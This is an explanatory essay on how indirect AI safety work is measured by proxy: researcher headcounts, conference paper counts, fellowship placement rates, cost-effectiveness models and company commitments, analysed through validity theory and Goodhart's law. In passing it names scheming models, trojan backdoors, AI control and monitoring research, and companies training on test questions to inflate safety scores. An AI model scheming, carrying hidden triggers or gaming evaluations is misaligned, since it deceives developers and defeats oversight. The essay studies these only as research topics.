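# Proxy measures and outside scorecards for indirect contributions to AI safety

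## Why indirect safety work is measured by proxy

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some of this work targets a specific danger. For example, an engineer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, and anyone can then test whether it refuses. Much of the field's work does not target a specific danger. People run training programmes for new researchers, draft standards, press companies to publish safety policies, and build tests for others to use. They hope to make an eventual catastrophe less likely by changing who works in AI companies and what those companies treat as normal.

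Nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, so funders and governments who want to know whether indirect safety work is effective rely on proxies. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Examples include the number of safety researchers and papers, signed commitments, scores on standard tests, and the grades that outside bodies such as the non-profit Future of Life Institute give to AI companies. Psychologists and evaluators of public programmes have argued about proxies since at least the 1950s, and most of their conclusions apply here with little change.

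### Diffuse contributions

The case for taking indirect work seriously comes from safety engineering, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied it to AI. (X-risk is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) Older methods of hazard analysis start with a failure mode, which is one way a system can fail, and trace a chain of events back to a root cause. For example, a chemical plant leaks because a valve stuck, and the valve stuck because an inspector skipped it.

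Hendrycks and Mazeika object that this picture assumes linear causes, with each event triggering the next. Real organisations have feedback loops and several causes acting at once. In the chemical plant, perhaps the inspector skipped the valve because the crew was short-handed and the production target was tight. Those conditions made every other failure more likely too, so replacing the valve leaves the plant about as dangerous as before, and the next accident could start at a pump. On this view, safety is an emergent property of the whole sociotechnical system, which includes people, rules, budgets and machines.

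If that is right, a funder who demands that every project show a direct link to a failure mode is assuming the domino picture, and will turn away work on background factors such as the short-handed crew. Such work makes a diffuse contribution, lowering risk through these factors without fixing any specific failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika list nearly thirty of them. One is safety team resources, which include whether a company has a safety team at all, how many people are on it and how much computing power they get. Others are standards, audits, incident reports, protection against human error, the cost of adding safety features, and the incentives of a research field, such as whether it rewards people for safety work that doesn't make models more capable. Competitive pressure raises risk, since a company that fears losing a race may cut corners or ignore troubling signs. Safety culture, meaning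 the attitudes of the people who build a system, is among the hardest factors to count, but Hendrycks and Mazeika repeat a judgement from the engineering literature that it is the most important one to fix.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's practical tool is the x-risk sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own papers. One item covers direct effects on hazards and failure modes, and the next covers diffuse effects and the factors behind them. In a later item, researchers name a way their work could hasten the danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in example sheets for five papers. For a paper on adversarial training, which hardens image classifiers by training them on deliberately misleading pictures, they listed safety culture among the diffuse effects, reasoning that the paper gave the field a metric to work on.

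That entry is plausible, but it includes no estimate of the effect's size and no evidence that anyone's culture changed. Almost any paper could make the same entry. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution at the top of the blank sheet that individual answers do not settle whether a piece of work matters for existential risk. They show that requiring a direct link is a bad test, but they leave open how to tell a real diffuse contribution from one that is only hoped for. Someone still has to find out whether the factor changed and whether the change did any good.

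### From the work to the risk

A proxy for indirect work has to stand for a chain with four parts: the work, an intermediate factor, company practices, and the risk. Suppose a fellowship trains forty people in AI safety (the work). The supply of safety researchers goes up (the factor), a company hires some of the fellows and tests its models more thoroughly before release (the practice), and the testers catch a dangerous capability that would otherwise have reached the public (the risk).

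Training people for AI safety work can fail to reduce risk at any of several steps. The graduates may take jobs improving products. The company may hire them for its safety team and then overrule them, or they may test carefully for the wrong danger. Graduates are easy to count exactly, but the count doesn't show whether any of these later steps went well. A rating of company practice measures something much closer to the risk, but it is much harder to do well because outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish.

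A separate difficulty is attribution, which means working out how much of a change would have happened anyway. Suppose the company's safety team grows from 50 people to 70, and fifteen of the twenty newcomers came through the fellowship. If the company would have found equally good people for twelve of those fifteen posts without it, the fellowship added three researchers to the team, and a report that credits it with fifteen overstates its contribution by a factor of five. Nobody observes the figure of twelve, because it belongs to what evaluators call the counterfactual, which the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines as the situation that might have come about without the programme.

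The social psychologist Campbell (1976) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that "often we cannot tell whether the project had any impact at all". He blamed events that would have happened anyway and the number of other projects aimed at the same indicators. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* describes the same obstacle where many actors are involved and results take time to emerge. AI companies fit that description well, since legislators, journalists, customers and their own staff all push on them at once. Even a perfect proxy for company practice could show that practice had improved but not who was responsible.

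### Why the outcome cannot serve as the test

The absence of an AI catastrophe does not by itself show that safety work is succeeding. Evaluators also have to look at the steps that connect the work to that outcome.

Medical statisticians meet this question whenever a small trial of a new treatment produces no bad reactions. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive how much such a result can rule out. If the chance of a bad event is p each time, then the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean run. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance, which works out as

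p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Put in ten catastrophe-free years and the limit is about 0.26. So ten quiet years rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities of catastrophe above about 26%. A world that ran a 20% chance of disaster every single year would still get through a decade unharmed about one time in nine. To bring the limit down to 1% a year would take 299 clean years. (There is a well-known short cut, the "rule of three", which puts the limit at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on side effects in medicine, recommends it for samples above thirty; for ten years it would give 30%, which is a little off.)

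Funders want to know whether indirect safety work has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose all such work worldwide had halved the annual risk, from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would then be about 90% instead of 82%, so a funder who saw such a decade would learn almost nothing about whether the risk had been halved.

This assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year and that the years are independent. AI systems become more capable every year, so quiet years with weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones, and the record is less informative than the formula suggests. Smaller harms happen often enough to count, but they are also a proxy, because using them to judge the risk of a catastrophe assumes that small and large harms have common causes.

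### Kinds of validity

Since the outcome cannot be measured directly, a proxy has to be judged on other evidence. Psychologists have long measured attributes they cannot see, such as intelligence, and their terms are useful for sorting that evidence. The attribute a measure is meant to capture is called the construct, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures that attribute. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that psychologists introduced construct validity for attributes with no single criterion to check against. How safely a company develops AI is such an attribute.

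A proxy can fail by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure, or by responding to something else. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of both. American health systems used the cost of patients' care to identify those who most needed extra care. Cost depends on how easily people can get treatment as well as on how ill they are. Black patients had different costs from white patients with the same needs, and in one system that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. A count of a company's safety publications could fail in both ways, because it would leave out work the company never writes up and would rise with the communications budget.

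Validity is strictly a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the measure itself. A headcount of safety staff may be valid evidence about hiring but worthless as evidence about caution. People who defend a proxy sometimes show that one interpretation is valid and then claim a different one.

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a scoring system that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those from other systems that also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and the agreement would hide the difference between arrests and crimes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026)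 makes the general point that indicators may agree because they have the same institutional bias. Two organisations that both rate AI companies from the documents those companies publish will tend to agree whatever happens inside the companies. Mukundan and colleagues add that anyone who combines several indicators into one index must defend the choice of components and weights, because those choices define what the index means and cannot be settled by statistical fit.

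A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcome that matters, which here is whether harm occurs. Nobody can check this directly for AI catastrophes. Jacobs and Wallach use the term more broadly, to cover predicting any related property that the measure does not already include, which makes partial checks possible. For example, researchers could check whether companies with high ratings later have fewer security breaches. A good result would support the rating, but it would not show that the rating predicts catastrophes.

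### How weak links compound

A proxy can correlate with good company practice, and good practice with low risk, without the proxy correlating positively with low risk. This is possible even if we generously assume that the first two correlations are both 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation.

The essay *When is correlation transitive*, from the forum LessWrong, proves the exact limits. Put every quantity on the same scale, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The proxy is then 0.6 times practice plus 0.8 times a leftover, meaning everything that moves the proxy and has nothing to do with practice. (The 0.8 comes from the requirement that the squares add up to one: 0.36 + 0.64.) Low risk is likewise 0.6 times practice plus 0.8 times a leftover of its own. Multiply the two together and the correlation between proxy and low risk comes out as

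0.36 + 0.64 × r,

where r is the correlation between the two leftovers. Since r can be anything from −1 to 1, the answer can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

How well the proxy tracks low risk therefore depends on r, the correlation between the parts of each that safety practice doesn't explain. In AI, a company's wealth can make r negative. Whatever its safety practice, a rich company can raise its proxy score by paying people to write long, careful safety documents, and it can also afford to train the most powerful models, which raises its risk. When r reaches about −0.56, the proxy has no correlation with low risk, and below that, a better score goes with more danger.

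With no information about the leftovers, the best guess for r is zero, which makes the proxy's correlation with low risk the product of the two correlations, 0.36. The product is also right if the proxy is connected to risk only through practice and the leftovers are unrelated. Another link of 0.6, such as one between a training programme and the staffing it is supposed to improve, lowers the figure to about 0.22. If the two correlations are equal, both must be above about 0.7 to guarantee a positive sign. Correlations that high are rare in social science, where, according to the essay, people consider 0.3 quite strong. Two links of 0.3 give an expected correlation of 0.09, but the true value could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

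Proxies can still be useful, but "A goes with B and B goes with C" is a much weaker argument that A goes with C than it sounds. Understanding what else causes the score to change is more useful than measuring either correlation more precisely.

### Goodhart's law

Unlike the fixed proxies discussed so far, proxies for safety change because people act on them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens.

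The regressional form can occur even when nobody behaves badly. Any proxy is the real thing plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scorers picks partly for noise. A funder who backs the five organisations with the most safety papers, for example, is choosing partly for safety work and partly for a habit of splitting results into many papers. If the proxy and the real thing follow the usual bell curves, the expected value of the real thing is the correlation times the proxy score, both in standard deviations from the average. At a correlation of 0.3, an organisation two standard deviations above average on the proxy should be about 0.6 above average on the real thing, with roughly a one in four chance of being below average.

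Sources differ on whether this counts as Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the four-way scheme, treats it as irreducible error that falls outside a law about things going unexpectedly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, calls it the form that seems easiest to beat, since anyone who knows the correlation can adjust high scores downward. That is true for well-behaved noise, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses noise with heavy tails, where enormous errors are uncommon but not extraordinarily rare. If the noise has power-law tails that are thicker than those of the goal, then among the very top scorers a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. A ranking is most at risk of this where an organisation can easily run up a huge score, as with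 a raw count of publications.

In the extremal form, the proxy works within the range people studied but fails outside it. Safety headcount might closely track real caution among companies with five to fifty safety staff, but stop doing so at a company that gives the safety title to a thousand people who mostly do product work. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand.

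The causal form occurs when the person in charge of the measure, called the regulator, sees that the proxy and the goal go together and changes the proxy, but the goal doesn't change. For example, if careful companies have tended to publish safety policies, a government might require every company to publish one. Having a policy would then no longer show which companies are careful.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that wants a good safety score without spending money on safety can train its model on the test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant also put in this category the story, possibly a legend, that people in India farmed cobras to collect a bounty colonial officials had offered for dead ones.

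Different forms of Goodhart's law need different remedies. Marking down high scores helps with the regressional form, but it doesn't stop people from gaming the measure, as the cobra farmers did. Keeping test questions secret prevents cheating but doesn't reduce ordinary noise in the scores.

### Campbell's law

The adversarial form is close to Campbell's law, which Campbell set out in his paper on planned social change. Under this law, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart and independently of him.

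The second half is more alarming, and Campbell's examples support it. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher who studied the practice believed that many of these confessions were false. This made the clearance rate inaccurate, and it also meant that courts gave the shortest sentences to the people who confessed to the most crimes. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails when planners set its target by weight and the smallest when they set it by number.

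Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and stories of this kind get collected because they are good stories. They show that rewarding a measure can distort the work, but not how often this happens. For AI companies, the equivalent of the nail factory would be a safety team that raises its score by spending the spring writing the disclosures a rating rewards, but whose safety practice gets worse because it has less time to test the next model.

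Campbell also compared voting and the census in Chicago. The city guarded its voting with elaborate precautions and its census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Jobs and money had depended on the votes for years, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. If he was right, evidence that a proxy worked well while nobody cared about it doesn't show that it will still work after funders and regulators start to act on it, so somebody has to validate it again.

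Campbell noted that an outside evaluator had caught the contractors in Texarkana, and he wanted institutions to be designed with such watchdogs. He also assumed, as many did, that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one, though he mentioned that Ridgeway, a colleague in the field, doubted it. That depends largely on whether the indicators fail separately. If five indicators all go up when a company publishes a longer document, they offer little more protection than one.

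## Counting safety researchers and safety papers

The simplest proxy for the effort going into AI safety is the number of people who work on it. Nobody keeps a register of them, so counts are estimates. These use full-time equivalents (FTEs) because many people divide their time between safety and other research. Two researchers who each spend half the week on safety count as one FTE.

### The headcount

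For a much-quoted count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), McAleese listed the AI safety organisations he could find, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents in each. He estimated that about 600 people worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count he made in 2022 found about 300 and 100, so his estimated total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years.

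This is a count of staff at organisations known for AI safety, and plenty of people do safety work elsewhere. A university researcher who studies how to align language models, but thinks of herself as a language-model researcher, doesn't appear in it. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion from 2024, McAleese himself suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than the new organisations. China is also thin on the list. One group at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 active technical FTEs, is the only Chinese entry on the technical side, yet the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* found Chinese authors on 12% of safety articles. (The Observatory is a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends.)

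The counts for the large companies may also be unreliable. The technical list gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together 15% of the total. One reader found the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and might have missed staff who work on safety some of the time. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, quotes a much broader estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which includes researchers at companies and universities.

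Readers corrected individual entries too. Apart Research, a non-profit, had appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and now appears once with 30. A Berkeley centre was listed at 10, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. A member of a Cambridge institute listed at 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. These errors partly cancel out in the total, but they make the list unreliable for any one organisation.

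The growth rate is less certain than the total. McAleese estimated past years by assuming that each organisation had had its 2025 staff since its founding, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. He agreed with a reader who remembered 2015 that his figure for that year was too high. By the same method, the technical groups on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 had 386 FTEs that year, so technical staff grew by a factor of about 1.6 by 2025. Comparing his separate 2022 and 2025 estimates gives a doubling, from 300 to 600. The 1.6 figure leaves out hiring by groups that already existed in 2022, and the doubling counts any group he overlooked in 2022 as growth. For organisations of the kind he lists, the true growth is probably between the two.

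Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for earlier years. The reader argued that if that pattern continues, the current count is too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese attributed the revision partly to his new rule for past years and partly to a longer list of organisations.

Newer counts cover only the big companies. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, whereas McAleese's figure six months earlier was 90 for four companies. Different definitions of a safety job probably explain more of that gap than hiring does. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports safety teams' share of all staff at five large companies, ranging from under 1% to under 5%.

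### Safety papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published in July 2026, counts the safety papers among all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading conferences in machine learning (ML). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes. The safety class covers frontier systems and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The other three classes are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to the paper.

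| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

This method has some advantages over a headcount. The classifier applied the same instructions to every year, so the criteria for safety stayed the same from 2019 to 2026. The prompts and the model's reasoning for each safety paper are public, so anyone can check and dispute them. But the dataset leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* therefore recommends reading the figures as a sign of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

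The measured share of safety papers also depends on how safety research is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the field has no widely accepted definition, so the Observatory had to write its own. Using that definition, it found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). The conference dataset gives 0.7% for 2019 to 2022. The figures differ partly because the Observatory counted from a much larger pool of papers and partly because its definition was broader and included ethics.

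### Why papers outgrew people

Between 2022 and 2025 the headcount grew 2.75 times, while safety papers grew more than 15 times, from 48 to 744. Policy and advocacy staff account for most of the rise in the headcount, and they rarely publish at these conferences (the dataset has 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years). Technical staff, who would normally write such papers, at most doubled. If they had written all the papers, output would have gone from about one paper a year for every six people to more than one per person.

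Part of the increase in safety papers came from the conferences getting bigger, so researchers did not become eight times as productive in three years. The conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, which alone would have multiplied the number of safety papers by about 2.5. The remaining factor of about six comes from the rise in safety papers' share of the total, from 1.0% to 6.1%.

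Newcomers seem to have written many of these extra papers. The researchers behind the dataset searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check the matches. They found such a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and for 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but across all years up to 2025 the share was about a third, compared with roughly a sixth in 2026. The search misses perhaps 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the drop. The dedicated safety community is publishing more than it used to, but everyone else's output of safety papers has grown much faster.

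These outsiders may have taken up safety research, or they may have continued the same research and changed how they describe it, which takes little effort. *You should go to ML conferences*, a LessWrong post that is broadly enthusiastic about the trend, observes that "because of safety concerns" is part of the motivation for hundreds of papers, and complains about the signal-to-noise ratio. The classifier reads only titles and abstracts, which is where authors explain why their work matters. Goodhart's law applies once funders reward the count, since adding one sentence may be enough to move a paper into the safety class.

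The field's subject also changed. The sharpest jump came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers went from 101 to 370. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and papers begun after its release were reaching the conferences. Once much of the field was studying language models, ordinary work on making those models behave counted as safety, because the category was built around frontier systems. A researcher who spent 2020 making image classifiers robust might have spent 2024 making chatbots resist manipulation, a real change of subject that doesn't add a new safety researcher to the field.

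Some of the growth must be real, because a few of the topics hardly existed before. Papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring models, and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) went from almost none to 142 in total. These papers are only 6% of the safety papers, so they cannot account for much of the rise.

The public data would allow a better test of whether relabelling drove the growth. If it did, the average score for how centrally papers deal with safety should have fallen as the count rose. Someone could also check what the researchers who wrote the 2025 safety papers were publishing in 2021. Until someone does this, the two counts are best treated as measures of different things. The headcount tracks employment at organisations that identify with AI safety, and the paper count tracks how much mainstream research is presented as relevant to it. Both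 rose, but so did almost everything connected with AI in those years, so the shared rise is weak evidence that either count measures the amount of useful safety work.

Paper counts are even harder to interpret for single companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) measured safety's share of what each company publishes, to see whether it matched the companies' reputations. It describes itself as an accurate measurement of something whose connection to the real question is dubious. One commenter pointed out that none of the companies publishes most of its research on making language models more capable, and that Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share. A company could raise its share by keeping more of its other work secret.

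### What the papers study, and who gets the credit

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. The next largest are alignment training, which teaches models to act as people want (457); adversarial robustness (298); and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four subdomains make up almost three-quarters of the total. The smallest are AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted (9); strategy and forecasting (8); "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it (5); biological risk (3); and the welfare of AI systems (2).

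The 73-fold gap between interpretability and control may overstate how much the field neglects control. Each paper gets a single subdomain, so a control paper about monitoring may be counted under monitoring. Some groups also publish mostly outside conferences, and McAleese's list has ten people at Redwood Research, which specialises in control. But the imbalance still matters when the total is used as a proxy for progress, because the total could double through interpretability alone without showing whether work on biological risk had changed.

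Crediting papers to organisations also takes judgement. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* assigns each paper a main organisation, which puts MATS, a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, first with 48 papers. The Montreal institute Mila has 46 and Google DeepMind 42. If one affiliated author is enough for credit, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first rule favours fellowships, because they get credit even when authors mention them only in the acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only if its own people led the work. The rule was also laxer for universities and institutes than for companies, which helped Mila.

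Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is acknowledged in the most papers, at 120, and the Long-Term Future Fund is second, at 10. An acknowledgement shows that the authors received funding, but some of them would have written the same paper with another grant.

### How training programmes measure themselves

Programmes that bring people into the field usually report what their alumni do afterwards. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of alumni from the first four MATS programmes. 72 alumni (46%) responded, and 78% of respondents described their current work as alignment or control research.

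The true figure could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 54% who didn't respond worked in safety, to about 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are more inclined to answer. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a later MATS survey, warns that its 123 respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay avoided non-response by compiling data on more than 600 alumni of various fellowships without asking them. He found that 80% were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted, and he describes the result as directional. Still, his figure is close to the MATS one despite the different method, which makes it more believable that most fellows end up in the field.

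Attribution is a worse problem for placement rates. Fellowships choose people who already want to work on AI safety and are good at research, so many fellows would have found safety jobs anyway. The later MATS survey asked alumni what the programme did for them, but they could only guess what would have happened without it. It would be better to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. If 80% of fellows and 65% of the near-misses were in safety jobs three years later, the programme would have led to safety jobs for about 15 in every 100 fellows who wouldn't otherwise have had them, or somewhat more if the near-misses had joined a rival fellowship. Even this estimate assumes that the fellows didn't take jobs the near-misses would otherwise have filled.

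### Quality-adjusted research years

The most ambitious attempt to quantify the value of these programmes is a set of models built for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, from July 2023, applies them to four student programmes. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other work is converted at fixed rates, with a professor counting as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

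The simplest example in the model is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60, which is 58 years. Without the programme they would all work on topics that don't matter for safety. The benefit is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs,

or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

This version treats research in 2080 as worth the same as research today. The full models discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that early researchers shape a young field and that powerful AI may arrive soon. At that rate, the 58 years count as about 2.9 years, and the programme yields 2.9 QARYs per million dollars. At 30%, which the Center also considered plausible, it yields 1.4.

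Other assumptions can raise the estimate just as much. The Center rates research on trojans (hidden behaviours in a model that a trigger can switch on) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. If the students work on trojans instead, the estimate rises from 2.9 to 29. If half of them would have done the same work without the programme, it then falls to about 14. The calculation multiplies all the assumptions together, so one doubtful guess directly affects the answer.

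The same thing happens in the estimates for real programmes. The table gives QARYs per million dollars after each successive group of assumptions is added to the model.

| Programme | Cost and numbers only | Adding career prospects | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, dropping out and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
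| MLSS, a summer course | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, the model gives 170 QARYs per million dollars for paying an outstanding scientist to work on trojans for a year. The scientist costs $500,000 and is counted as ten times as able as average, and the topic is counted as ten times as relevant, so the year starts out as 100 QARYs. Small discounts for delay and productivity reduce that to 84. Readers were baffled that one year of work could count as 84 until an exchange in the comments explained the number.

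The Center said that most of its inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which staff then adjusted for consistency. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to check the inputs for their programme. The Center also acknowledged in its report on the models that two reasonable views about which topics are relevant could change the result a thousandfold. The ranking of the programmes is more robust than the totals because delay affects them all in roughly the same way, but the student group comes first if delay matters a great deal and joint last if it hardly matters.

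So a figure like 340 mostly reflects the Center's opinions about which research is valuable. It can still be useful, because someone who disagrees can see which opinion to dispute and how much changing it would alter the figure, which a bare placement rate doesn't allow. But the QARY measures only research done, not whether a company used the research or whether any risk fell as a result. The models also leave out diffuse effects, although Dan Hendrycks, who gave the project its high-level guidance, had argued a year earlier that such effects deserve credit.

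### Does a larger field make AI safer?

One reason to care about the field's size is that it is small. In the discussion under his count, McAleese listed technical projects with a single aim, such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. These figures are approximate because he got them from ChatGPT with web search. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He had counted 600 technical safety researchers, far fewer than that. One reader agreed that a few thousand might be enough, but thought having too few people was much worse than having too many.

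A larger field doesn't guarantee progress, but some work won't get done without enough researchers. If the same two people have to invent a test for dangerous capabilities, run it on every new model and check each other's results, they will skip something. Extra people help most when a field is this small, so an increase in headcount is more valuable at 400 than it would be at 40,000.

The number of safety researchers can grow and still fall behind the number working on AI capabilities, however. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff. After five years at those rates, safety staff would have multiplied by 2.6 and capabilities staff, at 35%, by about 4.5. The number of safety staff per capabilities worker would have fallen by over 40%.

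By contrast, safety's share of conference papers rose about 25-fold. The two trends have different denominators. Companies don't publish most of their capabilities research on language models, so the count of accepted papers omits the most important part of the race between safety and capabilities. Staff numbers are a better comparison, but good ones are scarce. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. That figure counts postings rather than people, and most of the jobs have nothing to do with the most powerful models, so it indicates little beyond the size of the pool of AI developers.

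Counts also don't measure quality. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes from its data that the field should now focus more on the relevance and long-term impact of research than on increasing the number of papers and researchers. Scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk would have helped, but language models were poor at judging it, and human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. If experts can't agree on which papers matter, a funder who wants more good papers will probably have to read them to identify them.

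Some safety work may also do harm. Alignment training makes a model more obedient and therefore easier to sell, so a safety team can help fund the next, more powerful system. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against doing such research inside the leading AI companies, and criticises job boards for sending people there unprepared. A commenter asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind worked on safety at all. That is a fair challenge, because the companies would probably go on building models without a safety team. The answer depends on the job, but a headcount counts every full-time job the same. Someone who tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release gives the company a reason to wait, while someone who makes it follow instructions better may bring the release forward.

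A few alumni of safety programmes join these companies but don't work on safety there. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his data, or around 30 people, had done this.

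## Signed commitments and published safety frameworks as signs of changing norms

Counts of researchers and papers measure how much effort goes into safety, but not whether AI companies behave differently because of it. Signed promises and published policies seem closer to company practice, so people who try to spread safety norms often cite them as results. A norm here is a practice that companies expect of each other, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Companies can sign a document describing the norm without following it, and those that never sign may still follow it.

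### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and protect their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

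In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, and searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

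The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (Elsewhere in the paper the average is 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in the text and all three in the table of scores.)

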